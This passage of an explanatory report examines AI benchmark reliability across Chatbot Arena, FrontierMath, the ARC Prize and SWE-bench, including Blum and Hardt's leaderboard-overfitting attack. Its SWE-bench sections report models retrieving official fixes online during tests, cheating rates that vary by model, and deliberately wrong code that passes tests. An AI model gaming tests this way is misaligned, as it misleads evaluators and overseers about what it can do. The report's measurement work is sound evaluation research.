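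| Share of Arena data in training (%) | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. LMArena replies that the experiment involved no human voters and so shows nothing about Arena itself. The experiment still provides some evidence about Arena, because ArenaHard usually ranks models much as Arena's voters do. But this agreement may weaken once a developer trains on Arena data, since an AI judge and human voters could react differently to the changes in style.

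The MMLU result is also weak evidence of overfitting. There is no obvious reason why practice in answering open questions would improve a model's factual knowledge, so its score would probably stay flat even if it had become a better assistant. A better check would be to have people who don't use Arena vote on answers to their own questions.

Retired models are also hard to compare with newer ones. The study found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry model can link a retired model to a newer one through shared opponents, but only if the contests stay similar, and these changed. For example, Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

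In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through and retired one model at that point. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four models stayed. They chose the models' abilities to produce this difference, so the result shows only that retirement can change a ranking. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to pairings that appear less often. This corrects for uneven numbers of votes, but a retired model still has no votes on the newer kinds of question.

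### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta ran its private tests shortly before it released the Llama 4 models in early April 2025. One of these models, Maverick, reached second place on Arena. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were puzzled because the model didn't seem that good to them. Meta had entered a variant "optimized for conversationality" on Arena, which was different from the version they could use.

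LMArena responded within days that Meta should have made clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customised to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the publicly released version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

Luck can explain only a small part of such a result, since the best of 27 equally good variants gains about 13 to 22 points by chance. New votes would not have corrected the rest, because visitors would have kept voting for the customised model. Its rating would have been accurate for that model but irrelevant to anyone using the public one, so the remedy was to test the public model.

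Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later suggested that the problem went beyond Arena. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a January 2026 Ars Technica interview in which he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The remark fits what was already known about Arena, but it doesn't show which other scores were affected or by how much.

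Reporting scores from a different model for each benchmark can inflate results even if every score is accurate. Suppose three variants each score 80% on a different one of three tests and 70% on the other two. A developer who reports the best score on each test can advertise 80% on all three, although every variant averages 73%.

### The rules and ownership in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, addresses the Llama 4 problem. Only publicly available models qualify for the leaderboard. A developer may launch a model on Arena first, but must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public one.

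The rules on private testing have changed less. Developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle, and may withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Arena gives them the results privately and doesn't commit to publishing the number of variants or their scores. It did not adopt Singh and colleagues' proposals to ban the withdrawal of scores and to set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. It did adopt their proposal for a public list of retired models, and it now normally gives all public models an equal chance of appearing, with exceptions for new and leading ones.

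Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company partly owned by venture capital investors. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that the university's investment arm co-led funding rounds in May 2025 and January 2026. In October 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its revenue comes from paid evaluations. Arena ranks models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and LMArena (2026) lists all three among the companies it works with.

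## FrontierMath and the use of hidden questions

Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its visitors every day, but a test with fixed questions stays unfamiliar only if they are kept hidden. A developer who never sees the questions can't train a model on them, and the model can't look up the answers online. Hiding only part of a test also makes it possible to measure how much exposure inflates scores. If the questions are split at random, the exposed and hidden parts should be about equally hard, so if a model does much better on the exposed part, exposure is probably the reason. GSM1k was not made by such a split, so its questions had to be matched by hand to the difficulty of an existing test.

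Secrecy doesn't stop overfitting by feedback, however, because every reported score gives away a little about the hidden answers.

### Learning the answers from the scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and tells entrants only their overall score. An entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers and keeps the 500 or so that scored above 50%. These average about 50.6%. The entrant then answers every question by majority vote among the 500. The small advantages add up, and the combined answers score about 61%. The same method gets 50% on questions that don't count towards the reported score.

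Smaller tests are easier to attack. With 100 questions, 100 random submissions are enough to reach about 70%.

In general, after k submissions on n questions, this attack inflates the score by an amount that grows like √(k/n). If the entrant had fixed all k submissions before seeing any scores, the error would grow only like √((log k)/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 and √((log k)/n) by 1.4.

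Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, limited how often people could submit and rounded the scores slightly. Blum and Hardt proposed to limit the feedback instead. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 percentage point.
2. The organiser scores each new submission on the hidden questions.
3. If the score beats the entrant's last reported score by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and reports it.
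4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the last reported score.

A short run shows what the entrant learns:

| Submission | Actual score (%) | Must exceed (%) | Reported score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | – | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.3 | 71 | 71 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 72 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 72 | 71 |
| 6 | 73.6 | 72 | 74 |

The fourth and fifth submissions differ by almost 4 points, but the entrant gets the same reply to both. With 1-point steps the reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. The random-guessing attack stalls much sooner, because each new record makes the next one less likely.

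Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version reports a new score only if the improvement is larger than its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the previous best. If the results of the two submissions differ on a tenth of 4,000 questions, the new one has to improve the score by about half a percentage point.

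In an attack on 4,000 hidden labels, this version kept the error close to what chance alone would produce, while Kaggle's method gave strongly inflated scores. Blum and Hardt then reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, and the top ten hardly changed. The mathematical guarantee is much looser than these results. For k submissions and n questions, it bounds the error by a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions if the constant is 1.

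*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can itself allow severe overfitting when the test is small. An entrant with several accounts can collect several sets of feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Feedback is also very coarse on a small test. If two models disagree on 10 of 50 questions, the newer one has to solve four more than the older one before its developer is told of any improvement.

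### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

An attack that works in theory may be rare in practice. Kaggle's contests are a good place to check, because entrants submit answers to a whole test but see their score on only the public part. Their score on the private part decides the winner at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

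The contests showed little overfitting. In the 34 scored by plain accuracy, each contest's average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, but one of them had not split its questions at random, and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people. One of the largest contests received 35,247 submissions without visible overfitting.

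Roelofs and colleagues also looked for subtler signs of overfitting. In three of the four largest accuracy contests, large gaps between public and private scores were more common than chance would explain, especially among the best entries. Some overfitting may therefore have occurred, but it amounted to around a point or less. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of 15 years of contests, likewise finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

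Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason for this. People who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous one are more or less applying the Ladder themselves. They are trying to build a better model, and the random-guessing attack doesn't help with that.

The result may not carry over to tests of today's language models, because those tests are far smaller. The public parts of those four contests had between about 3,000 and 500,000 examples, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for the whole test. FrontierMath has a few hundred problems.

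### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer. Problems in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level.

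Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. A month later OpenAI advertised that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of it, up from an earlier best of 2%. Epoch AI revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the work. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and according to an online post that The Decoder cites, they had not known about OpenAI's role.

In January 2025 Epoch AI explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, which were still in preparation, and would get only the statements for those. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems but could not show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI had also promised not to train on the material, but Epoch AI's reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded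 by OpenAI* describes this as a verbal agreement.

The economist Paul Romer thought the held-out set was inadequate. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he had wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is reasonable, because a company that has only the problem statements can pay mathematicians to solve them or generate thousands of similar problems for training. Branford and Kraft go further and argue that the deal invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. That seems too strong, because a held-out set can still detect some kinds of score inflation.

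The held-out set came too late to check the original claim about o3. When Epoch AI ran its own test of the model in April 2025, it got a lower score than OpenAI had announced, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. This gap doesn't measure inflation, because the test conditions may have differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation, and may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used.

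### Shared and held-out problems compared

When Epoch AI added Tier 4, it withheld more from OpenAI. OpenAI received the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, but neither for the other 20. Epoch AI has published separate results on the two groups for three OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

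| Model and problems | Solved, shared with OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (either of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result.

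That is correct, but less reassuring than it sounds. If the two groups were equally hard and exposure made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are therefore probably easier for these models, and a difference in difficulty can hide inflation. The table would look the same if GPT-5.2 Pro could have solved only one of the shared problems without exposure and gained the other four from it. The three Tier 4 rows provide little more evidence than one would, because they use the same 48 problems.

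As with GSM1k, comparing several models would help separate difficulty from inflation. Models from other companies would work best, because their developers have access to neither group.

On Tiers 1–3 the gap is 10 points, in the direction that inflation would produce. Its standard error is about 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no inflation to an advantage of about 25 points on the shared problems. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take nearly 400 problems in each group. The comparison also cannot detect any benefit from knowing the problem statements, because OpenAI has them for all 290 problems.

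### From 42% errors to 97.6% solved

In May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 43 in Tier 4, two of them public.

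Scores from before and after June are not directly comparable, because a model that solved a problem correctly could be marked wrong if the official answer was wrong. Counting how often a model gave the same wrong answer as the official solution on the shared problems would have been a good test for leaks, because a model that does so has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the solution.

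OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives its Tier 4 score as 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. This score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI described the tier as saturated. Later that month, the model solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

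Such a high score is better evidence about inflation than the earlier comparisons were. Even if all seven problems removed from Tier 4 had been held out, 13 held-out problems would remain, and Astra missed at most one. Assuming that OpenAI had not received these problems in the meantime, access to solutions can't explain that result. With only 13 problems, the true success rate could still be as low as about 64%, but even that is well above the quarter of held-out problems that GPT-5 Pro had solved in two attempts.

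A correct answer doesn't always require the mathematics the problem's author had in mind. Models may search the web during the test, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other problems, noted that models had solved them with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The solutions were valid, but they are weaker evidence that a model can carry out the intended argument.

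### The ARC Prize's three sets

FrontierMath's division depends on which questions one company has seen, whereas the ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, divides its tasks by how they reach the model. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. The organisers use a semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the developers' servers. They keep a fully private set for a contest on Kaggle, where entrants submit programs that Kaggle runs without internet access.

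No developer has privileged access under this system, and the most secret tasks never leave the organisers' control. A model that did well on the public tasks but badly on the other sets would be suspect if the sets were equally hard. But the strongest protection applies only when developers hand their programs over to the organisers, which the companies with the leading models generally won't do.

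Feedback still leaks from the private set. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 independent programs each had a true success rate of 50%, the best of them would score about 69% by luck alone. The actual effect was probably smaller because real entries resemble one another. Still, 100 tasks is far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

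Hiding the tasks also does not correct for differences between harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state, but at most 62.7% with the standard harness.

### The price of secrecy

The errors in FrontierMath show a drawback of keeping questions secret. Thousands of mathematicians could have checked a public test, but only a small circle could see these problems, and it took about a year and a half to find out how many were faulty. Early human reviews had suggested that about one in 20 needed correction, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Public tests contain many errors too, and Epoch AI compares FrontierMath's error rate to ImageNet's, but outsiders can find and report the errors in a public test.

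Testing a model on hidden questions can also expose them to its developer. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast AI tests with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where students remember little of the paper and rarely pass it on. A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send the developer every question in full, and the developer can store it. After the first test, the question's secrecy depends on the developer. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual method, so the statements of all 48 private Tier 4 problems passed through OpenAI's systems, including 20 that OpenAI had never received before. There is no sign that OpenAI used them.

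One solution is for developers to submit their models to the testers, who run them without revealing the questions. The US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition software this way for years, using images the companies never see. Where that is impossible, the testers can replace questions after use. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use unpublished questions and exclude models that may have been exposed to them in earlier tests.

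The public also has to trust the keeper, who could choose questions that favour a client or make mistakes that nobody notices. Wohnig and colleagues object that private benchmarks shift authority to whoever controls the questions and the scoring. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to the kind of companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues worry that its clients' training data may resemble its tests, which would give their models an advantage even if no question leaked. (Developers' funding of benchmarks creates a similar conflict of interest.)

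Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring thresholds private while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their argument for secrecy draws on economic models of incentives. In one model, an employer can get workers to spread their effort more evenly by not telling them which of two sets of criteria will decide their pay. Likewise, a developer who doesn't know what a test will contain may have to improve the model more broadly.

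The proposal would help outsiders judge whether a test measures the right thing, but it would not have exposed FrontierMath's errors, which were in individual problems. Someone outside has to see the questions eventually to find such errors. Wohnig and colleagues suggest retiring a fixed share of questions after each round and releasing some of them for inspection. Before the test, the keeper would publish a hash of each question and answer. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. Outsiders could later use the hashes to confirm that the released questions were the ones used. They would still find errors only after the scores had come out, and the keeper would have to keep paying for new questions.

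Epoch AI has since tried a test that needs no hidden answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026 and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Anyone can read the questions, but a model can't have memorised solutions that nobody has found. This protection ends for each problem once someone publishes a proof, and the method works only for problems where a computer can check an answer without a known solution.

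## SWE-bench and the repair and replacement of a coding benchmark

Unlike FrontierMath, the SWE-bench coding tests are mostly public, and outsiders have found hundreds of faulty tasks in them. Evaluators who try to correct the scores have to account for both leaked solutions, which raise scores, and faulty grading, which mostly lowers them.

### From a bug fix to a graded task

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug fix. The model writes its own fix and gets credit only if it passes every test in two hidden groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code and are run again to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

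SWE-bench grades models with tests that a developer wrote to check one particular solution, so a different solution that works just as well may fail. The bug reports that models receive are also often vague, because project members could ask each other what they meant. When engineers screened the original SWE-bench for OpenAI in 2024, they flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

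### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests call a new function by name, so a model that chooses another name fails even if its code works. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests check the fixes for three bugs. The remaining 5.1% had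 other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that were difficult for o3. It equals 82 tasks, about 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time.

Some models did have information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in a later version.

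OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all recalled official fixes for some tasks, and Gemini reproduced details of one when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the official fixes and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for hints. The test proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered, so the results can't be used to work out how much to subtract from the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

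### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and withdrawn

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less prone to leaks. Its public part contains 731 tasks from 11 projects. Scale Labs, the company's research site, says that these projects use strong copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would discourage AI developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from private code. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored highest in the first evaluation, at 23.3%, with all models run in the same harness. Within eight months the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. Better models and harnesses probably account for much of this rise.

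In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and examined earlier attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers looked at each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

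Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description specifies one space but whose hidden test requires two. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The real share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong solution that passes isn't recorded as a failure.

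The record score is hard to reconcile with this audit. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers called 249 broken, which leaves only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests, which make a task easier to pass, were the main fault in about 69 of the 249. Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 broken tasks with other main faults. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, known them from training or looked them up. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too strictly.

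### Cursor's rerun with the answers out of reach

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how much models gained by looking up answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had a model read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. Opus found the official fix online in 57% of the attempts, and in the copy of the project's history that came with the task in 9%. Altogether, 63% of its successful solutions used a retrieved fix.

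Cursor then removed the history, blocked network access except to sites that distribute software packages, and reran the tests. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages.

| Test and model | Answers within reach (%) | Answers out of reach (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 |
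| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3 | 76.1 |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either test, so the correction changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. On the multilingual test, Composer 2.5 was almost 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 Max before the correction and more than 4 points behind after it.

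Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix for about 400 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed, but when it couldn't look anything up, it passed only about 100 fewer tasks and scored 73.0%. It could apparently pass most of those 400 tasks without looking up the fix, either by solving them or by remembering it. Marking every retrieved solution wrong would have cut its score much further, to about 32%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it sells its own models and promotes CursorBench, a private test that looks better if public tests are unreliable. But Cursor seems unlikely to have invented the problem, since its own model, Composer 2.5, lost more on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study. Jain says the company doesn't consider Composer's ordinary score on that test reliable.

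The size of the drop also depends on the instructions. Models looked for answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. The rate of cheating can also change quickly from one model to the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, by Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), compared models from the same company on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all of those models had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 had cheated on 24% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5 on 73% and Fable 5.1 on 11%. On a separate set of tasks, the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0%. The newer models may be more honest, but the test conditions also differed, and some may have had less access to the answers. Either way, an evaluator can't apply one model's correction to its successor.

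### Errors in opposite directions

Blocking lookups removes an error that raises scores, and leaves in place the faulty tests that lower them. Suppose a model can properly solve 70 of 100 tasks. Faulty tests reject 15 of its 70 correct solutions, and it looks up the answers to 12 tasks that it can't solve. Its score is 70 − 15 + 12 = 67. An evaluator can fix either problem or both:

| Faulty tests | Lookups | Score | Error |
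|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | possible | 67 | −3 |
| repaired | possible | 82 | +12 |
| left alone | blocked | 55 | −15 |
| repaired | blocked | 70 | 0 |

The original score is nearly right because the two errors almost cancel. Correcting only one of them makes the score a much worse estimate of what the model can do.

The errors also interact. A copy of the official fix passes even an unfair test, because the developer wrote the test for that fix. If the model also looks up the fixes for the 15 tasks with faulty tests, it scores 82. Blocking lookups then lowers its score by 27 points, although it could properly solve 15 of those 27 tasks. Something similar may have happened in Cursor's rerun. Opus 4.8 Max scored 73.0% without lookups, which is close to the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents did not find broken (72.6%). Some of the 14 points it lost may therefore have come from tasks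 that it could solve, but not in the exact way the tests required.

Even without lookups, faulty grading can raise one model's score and lower another's. The company Datacurve checked 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks in May 2026, using a language model to judge whether solutions were correct. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If a model correctly solves a fraction t of the tasks, its expected score is

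0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

A model that solves 60% of the tasks would score 49%, but one that solves 20% would score 22%. Scores are too high for models that solve less than about 26% of the tasks and too low for models that solve more. Repairing only the tests that reject correct solutions would raise the weaker model's score from 22% to almost 27%, further from its true 20%. The stronger model would score about 63%, much closer to its true 60% than before.

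These error rates are rough because they come from only 30 tasks. Under the formula, a perfect model would score only 76%, less than the 80.3% that a real model had reached. Either the rates overstate errors across the whole benchmark, or lookups and memory raised that model's score. Datacurve also makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and reported much lower error rates for it.

### 404 hours of repairs

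By October 2026 two groups had tried to correct both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro. One group's paper, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), describes both efforts. The other group's version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocks websites that host code and revises 102 tasks that earlier audits and public reports had criticised. With the leaks blocked, one model failed 186 tasks that it had passed before and passed 15 that it had failed. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 percentage points.

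Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed every task in the public set. They repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642 in V2. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last round of automated audits had flagged.

If a hidden test checked something that the instructions didn't mention, the engineers could add it to the instructions, but they couldn't change the test to match them. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, then had to solve the task from the revised instructions alone. If the test itself was faulty, the engineers usually discarded the task. The table sorts the 480 tasks by their main fault.

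| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading software or setup | lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | unclear | 15 | 6 |

By this count, faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by about seven to one. But the table leaves out cases where a model looked up the solution, which affected far more tasks than the score-raising faults in the table. During the repairs, a leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The 114 lost passes equal almost 16 points on the original benchmark.

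The repairs also recovered many passes. In the original version, two models lost 44 runs because the grader couldn't install its hidden tests over files the models had legitimately edited. The repaired grader lost no runs this way. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with corrected instructions. Before the corrections, 18 of these tasks were too hard for every system they had tested, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18. One such task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The old instructions led models to report "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample".

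V2 also blocks all network access except to the model itself, and grades each solution in a fresh copy of the project, so that changes made outside the submitted code don't count. The resulting scores are very high:

| Model | All 642 tasks (%) | 51 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
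| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

The difference between these scores and the old ones can't be attributed to the repairs alone, because the tasks, the grading and the newest models all changed. Lookups may have inflated the old record of 80.3%, while faulty tests may have lowered it. The V2 results suggest that the leading models can do nearly all of the tasks when the instructions are fair. However, the official fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't stop a model from remembering those fixes. They also advise against treating small differences between the top models' scores as differences in ability.

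Repairs like these need testing with fresh attempts. Luo and colleagues describe a task where an early repair blocked the route a model had used to reach the hidden material. Repeating the model's steps no longer worked, so the repair looked successful. But another copy of the material was still available, and one of seven new attempts found it. After a further repair, none of the new attempts found the material.

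Some organisations had already made their own repairs. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports fixes to the software that runs the test. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, removed the leaked project history before testing its Laguna models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Laguna M.1's resulting SWE-bench Pro score of 49.2% with 52.6% for a DeepSeek model and 50.9% for one from Alibaba's Qwen series, both taken from the developers' own announcements. If those models could look up answers, the comparison is unfair to Laguna. But Poolside also repaired unreliable parts of the tests' setup, which probably raised its own score, so it is uncertain which side the comparison favours.

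### Wrong solutions that still pass

V2's engineers mostly corrected instructions and grading software and wrote almost no new tests, so incorrect solutions could still pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for such solutions in a sample of 100 V2 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried twice per task to write code that would pass the tests without solving the problem, once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. Passing code counted as incorrect only if it then failed an additional test that the official solution passed.

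Sonnet succeeded on 23 of the 100 tasks. On another 35, its code passed, but Rajan's checks couldn't determine whether it was correct. With a sample of this size, the true share of vulnerable tasks could plausibly be from about 16% to 32%. Models judged which solutions were wrong, and no person checked their judgements. The result also depends on which model writes the solutions. An older Claude model wrote wrong solutions that passed for 11 of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, while Sonnet 5.5 did so for 28 or 29.

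This doesn't mean that V2 scores are 23 points too high, because Rajan asked the model for wrong solutions, whereas a model in an ordinary test is usually trying to solve the task. On DeepSWE, Sonnet could beat the tests on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but Rajan found only 12 confirmed errors (0.9%) among 1,344 passing solutions from the five best models he could check. He considers 0.9% a lower limit. If the ratio between those two rates were the same for V2, about 2.6% of passes would be wrong. That would be a small error in any one score, but about as large as the gap between the first and fourth models in the table above.

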